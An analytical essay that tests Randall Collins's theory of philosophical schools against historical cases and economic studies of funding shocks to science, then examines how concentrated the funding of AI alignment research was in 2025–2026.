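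The institutions of the new philosophy also came after its networks. In the 1620s the friar Marin Mersenne began a circle of correspondents in Paris that included Descartes and many of his critics. Henry Oldenburg later extended the circle to England, and Collins treats it as the organizational basis of the French and English scientific academies of the 1660s. The members had been exchanging arguments for about forty years before governments gave them official institutions.

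### The Idealists and the University of Berlin

Collins observes that all the major works of German Idealism appeared within 38 years, from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1781 to Schopenhauer's *The World as Will and Representation* in 1819. Fichte, Schelling and Hegel once lived in the same house. Collins connects the movement to the research university system, which gave philosophy faculties their independence.

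The University of Berlin, the model for that system, opened only in 1810. Prussia wanted to replace its university at Halle, which it had lost after its defeat by Napoleon in 1806. Fichte had already set out his philosophy in 1794, Schelling had published his *System of Transcendental Idealism* in 1800, and Hegel his *Phenomenology of Spirit* in 1807. So the university cannot explain where these ideas came from, although it may explain why they dominated German philosophy afterwards.

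Collins places the Idealists during the struggle to transform the universities, much of which took place at the smaller University of Jena in the 1790s, and he does not claim that Berlin came first. Even at Jena, though, success in print came before the post. *german idealism the thought of modernity* describes factions for and against Kant forming across the German lands within a few years of his book. Karl Leonhard Reinhold's letters on Kant's philosophy, published in 1786 and 1787, were so popular that Jena gave him a chair to teach it, the first of its kind. The chair, which Fichte held from 1794 to 1799, then helped to spread the philosophy further.

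Kant had made his career at Königsberg under the old system. Collins points out that the first *Critique* rules out the sort of philosophy his successors built on it, and that it took an organized group to turn his work into a movement. In this account Fichte was the organizer and Kant the intellectual founder, and a successful group needs both. This convincingly explains how Kant acquired his place in history, but it is weaker evidence for the role of the material base, because the group formed through friendship and reading as well as through jobs.

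The new university favoured the Idealists as a school, but it did not particularly favour Fichte, who had done most to create it. He served as its first elected rector, but his influence was waning by the end of his life in 1814, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Gottlieb Fichte*. Hegel, who had no part in the founding, arrived in 1818 and became Berlin's dominant philosopher.

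### What the critics say, and how Collins might answer

The misplaced dates weaken Collins's claims about the material base more than his theory as a whole, and one reviewer considered the material base a minor part of that theory. Most of the published criticism concerns other things. In *What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies Says about Sociological Theory*, Goodman (2001) finds important insights in the large-scale account of conflict between schools and more problems in the small-scale account of how individuals come to think as they do. The misplaced dates mostly weaken the large-scale account, which Goodman prefers.

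*The Curious Historical Determinism of Randall Collins* (2003), by a sociologist and a philosopher, questions Collins's search for universal patterns of intellectual change and calls for both disciplines to interpret creative work more and explain it less. Gilbert makes a related complaint, that Collins repeats faults the sociologist Norbert Elias had found in Talcott Parsons's grand theory.

Collins had already answered the general objection in his introduction, where he argues that people who deny the possibility of any general theory of ideas are themselves proposing one. He is also less of a determinist about individuals than the charge suggests. He writes of the gifted thinkers whom history ignores that "the field could just as well have been built upon them". The number of places is limited, but who fills them is partly luck. His forecasts are also very loose. Quinton notes that Collins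 can say only that philosophy will continue to have divisions and alliances, with creative periods and stagnant ones. This leaves the theory open to the opposite complaint, that it rules out too little.

*Content and values.* Some critics think Collins ignores what philosophers care about. Quinton cites entirely new ideas, such as Anselm's proof of the existence of God, and doubts that anyone could get them by recombining older material. Collins replies that abstract ideas exist only where a network of intellectuals is already focused on its own disputes. That could well be true, but it might not explain why this particular proof seemed worth discussing for 900 years.

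Fuller's version of the objection concerns ethics and politics. Collins (2000) argued in *Reflexivity and social embeddedness in the history of ethical philosophies* that questions of value do less to direct intellectual change than questions about reality and knowledge, because positions on values stay the same for very long periods. Fuller replied that many great philosophers regarded their ethics as the whole point of their work. He also suspects that abstract theories were often a safe way to express dangerous opinions. Empiricism, for example, may have begun as a way to secure minimum agreement between people who could not resolve their religious quarrel.

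If Fuller is right, Collins has missed one way that political and religious interests enter philosophy. The idea is hard to test, since a philosopher who successfully hid a political opinion will have left little evidence of it. Fuller's account of recent ethics is more concrete, and it supports the view that a material base matters. In the twentieth century, he says, moral philosophers gradually lost the future priests and civil servants they used to teach, and the interesting arguments about how to live moved to professions such as medicine, law and business. Ethics kept developing in those fields because it had new students and new problems there, while academic moral philosophers increasingly talked to one another.

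Collins ranked philosophers by the number of pages they receive in later histories, which gave him 136 major, 366 secondary and 2,152 minor figures. Quinton finds some of the results odd. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, whom specialists never took seriously, is major, while Giambattista Vico, who worked in Naples without any intellectual equals nearby, is only secondary. Arcesilaus is also major, and Quinton suspects that Collins needed him to reach two great names per generation. But Quinton defends the method, since the histories Collins used are detailed and scholarly, and most of the rankings seem reasonable.

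The rankings make it hard to test the effect of a material base. Later historians can give pages only to philosophers whose books survived, and books survive where institutions copy them. Much of Dharmakirti's work reached modern scholars through Tibetan translations. A Buddhist philosopher of equal talent whose books burned at Nalanda would now appear as a minor figure or not at all. Collins could fairly reply that he set out to explain lasting reputation, not talent. But in that case, part of the link between institutions and greatness exists because institutions preserve books.

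The most serious problem for the material part of the theory is that an investigator who already knows when philosophy flourished can usually find some institution that changed beforehand. Collins counts new schools, new religious movements, the decline of old ones, court patronage, research academies and publishing markets as changes in the material base, and few generations have passed without at least one of these. In China, the suppression of Buddhism in 845 and the examination reforms of the 970s could each be named as a cause of Neo-Confucianism, and the reforms look like the better candidate mainly because they came closer to it in time.

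Collins does something like this with Russia in the preface to the translation. He sees a burst of creative work there in the early twentieth century, observes that other countries had such bursts after educational reform, and suggests that the Russian university reforms that began in 1889 were responsible. He offers this as a conjecture for specialists to examine, but he still reasons from the flourishing of ideas back to a suitable reform.

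A defender could meet the objection by using only events that historians date without reference to the philosophers, such as the sack of Athens in 86 BC, the Chinese suppression of 845, the fall of Nalanda around 1200 and Prussia's defeat in 1806. Collins's account does fairly well on this stricter test when institutions were destroyed. After losing their buildings and teachers, schools merged, shrank or moved abroad, usually within a few generations. His account of new institutions is weaker, because Neo-Confucianism and German Idealism both had their main ideas and a substantial following before they were adopted by the institutions that made them dominant.

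## What happens to science when funding or posts suddenly change?

Economists have tested how money and posts affect science by studying sudden gains or losses of funding or posts whose timing had little to do with the quality of anyone's ideas. They compare the affected researchers with similar researchers who were unaffected. If the affected group publishes 20% less afterwards and the comparison group 5% less, the event probably accounts for about 15 percentage points of the drop. This assumes that the two groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more plausible if their output followed similar trends beforehand.

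### Emergency grants after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, state money for one of the world's largest scientific workforces almost disappeared. By 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, where most basic research took place, and by about a third in industrial laboratories and in higher education. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) cites these Russian government estimates.

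In 1993 the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists. Applicants needed three papers in approved journals since 1988. Ganguli used this rule to compare scientists who qualified because the oldest of their three papers came out in 1988 with those who just missed because theirs came out in 1987. The two groups had similar publication records and had started their careers at about the same time.

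Many eligible scientists never applied, so meeting the eligibility rule raised the chance of a grant by only 15 percentage points. It also raised average output in 1994–1997 by about 0.4 papers. If the grants caused that whole difference, each one produced between two and three extra papers (0.4 divided by 0.15). The full statistical model gives 1.9 extra papers per grant. Scientists who just missed eligibility averaged 1.7 papers. A grant also raised a scientist's chance of still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%.

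Dividing by a number as small as 0.15 magnifies any error, so the true effects could be much smaller. Ganguli also compared everyone who just qualified, with or without a grant, with those who just missed, and found that those who qualified published about 20% more papers a year. The effect on staying in science appeared only outside Moscow, where scientists lacked the city's other donors and better-paid jobs. Neither comparison measures the damage from the collapse itself, because both groups lived through it.

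Ganguli (2017) concludes that grants bring high returns when money is scarce relative to trained people, and contrasts this with earlier findings of negligible effects. Soros intended his International Science Foundation only as a stopgap, and cut it back after about three years even though other donors had not followed with more permanent grants, as Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*.

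Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States after 1992, so their arrival can be used to test whether an established field has room for more people. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped with the newcomers' published less than other American mathematicians, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. Collins would expect this if attention is limited. But university jobs and journal pages are also limited, and a shortage of either could produce the same result.

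### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. About a decade later, Allied bombs wrecked some science departments but not others. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) used both events to compare the effects of losing scientists with the effects of losing buildings and equipment.

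Losing 10% of its scientists to dismissals reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to bombing reduced it by 0.05. Departments eventually recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted. Losing a star scientist reduced output far more than losing an average one.

The comparison somewhat understates the importance of buildings, because governments rebuilt them after the war, and 10% of a department's staff may not be equivalent to 10% of its premises. Equipment has become much more important to many sciences since the 1940s, so I expect the gap would be smaller today in a field that depends on particle accelerators or large computers.

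Dismissals that hurt a department did not always hurt its school of thought as much, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad. The Frankfurt School survived this way. Its institute lost its home in Germany in 1933, but its director had already moved the endowment out of the country, and the members continued their work at Columbia University in New York.

### When researchers can look for other money

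In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 core papers from before the policy. They did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, which was an equally exciting subject at the time but which the policy did not cover.

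The study did not use other stem cell research as its main comparison because scientists who could not get money for embryonic cells might have moved to adult or animal cells. The growth of that work would have made the damage to embryonic cell research look worse than it was.

American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35–40% below the expected level, but most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003. Scientists at the top 25 universities recovered nearly all of their loss, and work with foreign partners declined less than purely American work. Furman and colleagues infer from their interviews that the leading universities found other funders.

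These estimates are based on only sixteen papers. The method also measures American research relative to research abroad, so a surge in other countries would look like an American decline. Conditions favoured recovery in this case, because the subject was fashionable and many scientists thought the policy was wrong.

Researchers in less famous fields also find some replacement money, but it can change their work. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 people on research grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They compared people whose narrow field had a temporary cut of at least 40% in federal funding with people whose field never had such a cut.

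The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14% and their publications by about 15%. In fields that had any private funding, that private funding rose by 29%. Researchers became about twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but about 80% less likely to found a high-technology company. Publications tended to fall more among basic and highly cited papers, and the additional patents were of lower quality.

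Company contracts probably explain part of this. When a private firm owned one of the patents, that firm was also funding the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. Babina and colleagues measured who owned the results and how basic they were, but not whether researchers came to agree with their sponsors. They also cannot fully separate the effect of having less money from that of having a different funder.

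A larger and longer cut did more lasting damage. The US Department of Defense was one of the biggest funders of university research until 1970. Its funding then fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that universities afterwards had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

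The American grant cuts that began in 2025 are too recent for comparable estimates of their long-term effects. By January 2026 the government had cancelled or suspended nearly 2,000 National Science Foundation grants. According to Social Science Space's *SSRC Stands Up Economic Research Rescue Fund* (2025), the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, opened a rescue fund for economists and expected most requests to be for $25,000 to $50,000. The council warned that philanthropy could replace only "a tiny fraction" of the lost money.

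These cuts will also be harder to interpret. Agencies had begun to scrutinize grants that used words such as "diversity" and "climate change", so the subject of the research partly determined who lost money. A later fall in papers on those subjects could result from lost funding or from caution among researchers who kept theirs.

### The price of a new topic

Funders often try to change what scientists study by offering money for a particular subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does this with competitions that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used scientists' decisions about whether to enter these competitions to estimate how much money would persuade them to change topics.

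*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change research direction by 30%, and none of the NIH's common grants pays that much. Scientists mostly entered competitions close to their existing work. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the advertised topic had roughly 100 times the effect on whether they entered as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

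Applicants who won NIH funding published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had advertised, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers found this by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget.

The $4 million figure is inferred from who applied, and it covers established biomedical scientists with specialized training and laboratories. A graduate student choosing a first topic has much less to give up. A donor could therefore change a field considerably by paying for newcomers, even if hardly anyone already in it changed topics.

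### Scientific writing and the madrasas

Over several centuries, new posts may change what a society's scholars write about. Chaney (2023), in *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, collected records of 31,888 authors in the Islamic world who died between 800 and 1500. The share who worked on science fell by more than half, while the share with a recorded connection to a madrasa, a college of Islamic law, rose from almost nothing to more than 7%.

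The number of scientists fell along with their share, so the share didn't fall only because there were more religious authors. The records include about 210 scientists who died in the tenth century and fewer than 50 who died in the fifteenth. In a catalogue from Ottoman Anatolia, commentaries on earlier books rose from under 10% of works before 1000 to over 30% in the fifteenth century.

Chaney argues that conservative religious leaders gained political power from the eleventh century and made scientific work less rewarding. Science had also depended on secular officials, who paid for translations and used mathematics in their work, and the share of authors who were such officials also fell. The best evidence is that science declined first in the east, and madrasas also spread from east to west, reaching Islamic Spain only in the fourteenth century.

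However, madrasa posts alone don't easily explain the western figures. The share of scientists there fell from about 2.9% before 1000 to 0.5% in the fifteenth century, when hardly any western authors had a recorded madrasa connection. Other signs of religious authority, such as honorific titles, had become more common, so political power may matter more than the posts. Chaney acknowledges that the changes were too slow and the data too limited to separate these explanations cleanly.

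### Neural networks before they worked

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Neural networks attracted great interest around 1960. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured a rival approach to AI, published *Perceptrons*, a book proving that the simplest networks could not learn certain basic distinctions. Networks with more layers could in principle make these distinctions, but there was no widely known way to train such networks.

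Neural networks lost favour at about the time that military funding for universities was falling, so it is hard to separate the effect of Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* from that of the cuts. The general cuts do not explain why symbolic AI, the rival approach, kept its leading position, since it also depended on military money. Minsky and Papert's criticism and their standing in the field probably both mattered.

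Neural network research revived in the 1980s, when a practical training method became popular, then declined again in the 1990s. Other methods had tidier mathematics and often worked as well on the small data sets of the time. By the early 2000s, many researchers regarded neural networks as a dead end.

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The programme paid mainly for regular meetings, some research time and help for students, while the members' universities kept paying their salaries. In Collins's terms, CIFAR gave a scattered group the kind of meetings that build confidence and let people hear early about one another's results.

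The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. CIFAR's meetings could not have supplied the photographs, which Fei-Fei Li's group in the United States had assembled, or the chips, which the games industry had paid to develop.

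Researchers outside the CIFAR programme were also making progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won image-recognition contests in 2011 with neural networks trained on graphics cards. Neural networks would therefore probably have succeeded without CIFAR, though perhaps later and with different leaders. The example is also subject to selection bias, because people remember CIFAR for supporting an idea that succeeded and mostly forget the small programmes that supported ideas that failed.

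After 2012, much of the field of computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. These researchers had seen neural networks beat their own methods on a test they accepted. Although it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics, a convincing result can apparently persuade people whom a grant would not.

### What this means for a small school

A funding cut can reduce output within a year or two, but researchers who already have funding get some protection. Babina and colleagues found effects only among people who had no recent award when the cut came. The first of the five predictions drawn from Collins, that a school loses members after a delay, therefore looks reasonable. In modern science, though, the delay may be closer to the length of a grant than to a generation.

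Established scientists rarely seem to change topic because funding moves. They look for another funder, and if they fail they may leave research, as many did after the Soviet collapse. Young researchers are the most vulnerable, because they lack permanent posts and the reputation to attract a new funder. A funder who wants to change a field will probably have more effect on who enters and who stays than on what its senior members believe.

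Waldinger gives good reason to think that losing scientists harms research more than losing buildings. The evidence that losing scientists does more harm than losing money is weaker, because a long shortage of money also drives scientists out. Small grants to Soviet scientists were enough partly because they arrived before the scientists had left. The same $500 would have done much less for someone who had spent five years in another career.

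None of these studies followed rival schools within one field. Most counted papers, patents or careers, and a field's output could stay the same while one school replaced another. Averages over thousands of scientists are also a poor guide to a group of 20, which might never recover from losing its best-known member and the two students most likely to take over.

Small schools may also find it harder to replace a funder. American stem cell researchers worked at rich universities, on a subject that many outsiders already considered important. A school whose own field thinks it is mistaken has fewer places to apply. But it may need very little money. CIFAR could help keep a group together by paying for meetings and some research time, but it could not have done so if the universities had dismissed the members.

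## Who has paid for alignment research, and how concentrated is the money?

Since about 2015, most philanthropic money for alignment research has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. It mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Governments, AI companies and venture investors now pay for some of the work too. But Coefficient Giving still supplied roughly three-quarters of what the main philanthropic donors gave in 2025, so a change in its priorities could affect several camps at once.

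### From a few million dollars to a billion

In 2014 few people outside MIRI and a handful of university institutes earned a living from alignment research. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy began funding the field. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from about $1 million that year to $43 million in 2017, though $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and now the company behind ChatGPT.

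Some of the largest gifts came from cryptocurrency fortunes. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute coins then valued at $665 million. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave perhaps $32 million to AI safety in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has been steadier. Until 2026 it mostly distributed the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It organized $33 million in gifts in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a donor directory from Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a public site for funding proposals.

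Governments became major funders in 2023, when Britain promised £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. Other programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union bring the documented government total to about $340 million, which is surely too low because it omits many running costs. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than that documented total, to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). Before then, public money had looked for a while as if it might overtake philanthropy.

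Venture investors want a return, so they pay for safety work that customers will buy. From 2023 on, they put about $268 million into five young companies. Only one of these, Goodfire, which received $50 million, works mainly on interpretability. Most of the remaining money went to firms that protect AI products from attack, such as Protect AI. This work benefits their customers but has little to do with the hidden goals of future systems.

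The biggest gap in the record is AI companies' spending on their own alignment staff, because salaries don't appear in any grant database. In about 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture had between 25 and 95 safety staff, at a cost of roughly $300,000 to $600,000 each, including overheads. Multiplying staff numbers by cost per person gives a rough estimate of $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19–54 million.

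The figure must be far higher now. At $600,000 each, the 500 or more model-training staff in Arb Research's catalogue would cost at least $300 million a year, though much of their work is ordinary product development. Pay has also risen. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at the large AI companies, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If even half of the 500 count as alignment researchers, the companies may have paid for about as much alignment work in 2025 as all donors except Coefficient Giving combined.

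Companies also give smaller sums to outsiders. Several leading developers set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023, which now appears to be winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. That gift is hard to compare with cash, because Nvidia's cost may be well below the list price and computing power can't cover a theorist's salary.

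### The largest donor's share

These figures for AI safety come from Manifund's update of 1 November 2026. The 2026 column mixes announced grants with targets and guesses, so the last column gives the basis for each figure.

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate; the foundation was finalizing more than $130M of grants in June |
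| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit ("up to"), covering other causes too |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations already published |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit particularly interested in cooperation between AI systems and in their welfare. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

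For 2025, the five donors' giving adds up to 409 + 0 + 60 + 30 + 35 = $534 million. Coefficient Giving's share is 409 ÷ 534, or 77%. For 2026, the total is 1,000 + 250 + 200 + 100 + 64 = $1,614 million, and Coefficient Giving's share is 1,000 ÷ 1,614, or 62%. Funding would become less concentrated even though the largest donor would more than double its giving.

That conclusion depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its grants in this area by 1 November. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 73%, only slightly lower than the year before. Some of the $250 million may be of no use to any alignment camp, because what the foundation calls AI resilience includes defence against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people.

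Adding the eight smaller funders in the directory lowers the shares to about 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. But two of these funders have estimates only for 2026. One is Astralis, a pooled European fund that expects to give about $100 million in 2026. Astralis was already making grants in 2025, so leaving those grants out overstates the drop in concentration.

Coefficient Giving's figures for 2025 and 2026 also cover different things. The $409 million for 2025 combines its AI fund with a fund for catastrophic risks in general. For 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives an expected total of over $1 billion for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. It lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026, although Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics.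 The comparable AI figures are $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. If $351 million is used instead of $409 million, Coefficient Giving's 2025 share is 74%.

The $1 billion is still much more than it will spend on alignment research, because the sum also covers fieldbuilding, which includes courses, offices and events, and security, which includes protecting AI companies from theft. In 2025 Coefficient Giving put $157 million into technical AI safety research, less than half of the $351 million.

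### Money that passes through several hands

If Coefficient Giving gives $100 to a smaller fund, which gives it to a researcher, a table that lists both donors will total $200. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals for years, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Longview mostly recommends grants that other people pay for, so the same grant could appear under both Longview's name and the donor's.

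Some programmes combine money from different kinds of funder. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute, includes contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropists, so it could be counted as government, company or philanthropic funding.

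Manifund judges that double counting does not much change the overall picture, which is probably right for the totals. It matters more to a researcher counting the independent funders they could apply to. Moskovitz became a second funder of SFF in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main round. If that is in addition to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, donors backed by Moskovitz's money account for 64% of the table, up from 62%. The change is larger for applicants, because almost half the money at SFF, the main alternative to Coefficient Giving, now comes from Moskovitz too.

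Small grants show the same pattern. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has filled much of the gap with 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all in 2026. But BlueDot received a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and this September it took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers.

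Grant decisions are less concentrated than the money. Twelve part-time advisers recommended SFF's 2026 grants. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, has fifteen evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. A camp that fails to persuade one evaluator may therefore persuade another, as long as the donor hasn't ruled out the whole subject.

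FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, lists several supporters but may depend mostly on one. It announced more than $30 million of commitments for 2025 "from a diverse group of leading organizations", and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters. But Longterm Wiki (2026) reproduces a record of one $28.675 million grant from Coefficient Giving, dated September 2025. If the total was only slightly above $30 million, about 95% of it came from that donor.

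New groups without a large donor still struggle to raise money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch announcement for a public funding site, warned that the field was about to receive billions of dollars without enough people or systems to distribute the money well, especially to smaller projects. The site's first round drew 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33 of them.

### Why published totals disagree

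Figures for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety differ severalfold. For 2024, one reading of its grants database puts technical safety spending at $28 million, the chief executive's letter puts it at $46 million, and the September 2026 announcement gives $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding combined. The last two could easily both be right, since the $168 million covers more categories. The gap between the first two is harder to explain, but the most likely causes are late entries in the database and different definitions of technical safety.

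Totals over many years vary too. Open Philanthropy's best-documented individual grants add up to about $177 million, its yearly totals up to 2024 add up to about $305 million, and a broader search of its database gives $336 million. A list of well-known grants will miss many small ones, and a yearly total may include grants that nobody assigned to a research topic. People also sometimes count grants twice by adding them to a yearly total that already includes them.

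SFF's totals of $53 million, $144 million and $216 million also differ, mostly because they cover different periods and causes. The $216 million covers all its gifts up to autumn 2026. Subtracting the $64 million for 2026 leaves $152 million, close to the middle figure. Subtracting the totals for 2024 and 2025 as well leaves $76 million up to the end of 2023. The $53 million counts only AI safety and seems to stop at about the same date, which would make AI safety about 70% of SFF's giving up to then.

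Multi-year grants distort annual totals because a database usually records the whole sum on the day of the award. FAR.AI's $28.675 million covers three years, so it adds almost $29 million to the 2025 total but funds less than $10 million of work a year. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If all three grants count in full towards 2026, they make up nearly 30% of the expected $1 billion, even though the recipients will spend much of the money after that year.

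The 2017 OpenAI grant is an older example. One estimate puts the whole field's spending that year at about $9 million, less than a third of the grant. But the grant was meant to last three years, and most of OpenAI's work was not safety research. Both numbers are defensible, but a graph that used the larger one would show a boom and collapse in alignment research that did not happen.

Public records also lag behind funding decisions. On 1 November the database pages for Coefficient Giving's two relevant funds listed only $287 million of grants for 2026 and omitted the Resolution grant. A researcher who relied on those pages would conclude that the funder's giving had fallen since 2025.

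Gifts also differ from spending. The $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute would be one of the largest entries in any list of donations, but the institute's list of grants for 2025 totals $7.08 million. Counting the gift in 2021 suggests that the field suddenly had far more money that year, even though one organization held most of it.

The broadest count is Manifund's grants database, Trace. It covered $2.8 billion when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. The increase includes older grants and revised estimates as well as new money. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that the totals for donors who don't report their grants are estimates. Individually documented grants up to the middle of 2026, excluding donors' yearly totals, add up to about $764 million, less than a quarter of the November total.

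Estimates of funding levels differ so much that comparisons work best within a single series that keeps the same definition, such as Coefficient Giving's $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion. Those figures leave little doubt that funding has grown enormously since 2024, but they are much less useful for judging questions such as whether governments overtook philanthropists in a particular year.

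### Donors' wealth and the price of AI shares

Several of these donors invested early in the industry whose risks they pay people to study. Tallinn led the first large investment round in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in May 2021. Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic also took part. In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), which does not name the nonprofit or give the size of the stake.

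Coefficient Giving has tried to limit the conflict of interest. When it or Good Ventures invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, they now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that neither gains financially from the policies it supports. The field's future funding still depends partly on AI companies, because the newest donors' wealth is largely in AI shares.

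The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. The stake was then worth roughly $130 billion, based on what private investors were willing to pay, because OpenAI had no public share price.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, but the company's listing documents call these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

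At about $95 a share, the fund, the staff pledges and the company's match were worth an estimated $156 billion, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. The share price fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The same shares would have been worth about $121 billion at the low and $175 billion at that close. The difference is more than 30 times what the five donors in the table expect to give in 2026.

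The value of the founders' pledge has changed just as quickly. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price in October. At the listing price less than a month later, the same 80% was worth $112 billion.

Nobody knows how much of this will reach alignment research. The founders have not decided on recipients, and nonprofits in global health and animal welfare are hoping for a share. The first $500,000 from a separate $50 million company gift went to groups such as a food bank and a homeless shelter in the San Francisco area. Still, the fund, staff pledges and match were together worth $144 billion on 23 November. One percent of that would be $1.44 billion, nearly as much as the five donors are expected to give in all of 2026.

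In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger said "we have basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving might become, and he rejected the label "Anthropic Foundation". Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed across all causes in 2025, so it does not yet depend on Anthropic's staff, though it could if they choose it as their main channel for donations.

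Shares in AI companies fell heavily in the weeks around Anthropic's listing. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic's market value on its first day was over $1.3 trillion, well below the $2 trillion investors had once expected (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). The company's 5% fund was worth $74 billion on 23 November, compared with the roughly $100 billion it would have been worth at a $2 trillion valuation.

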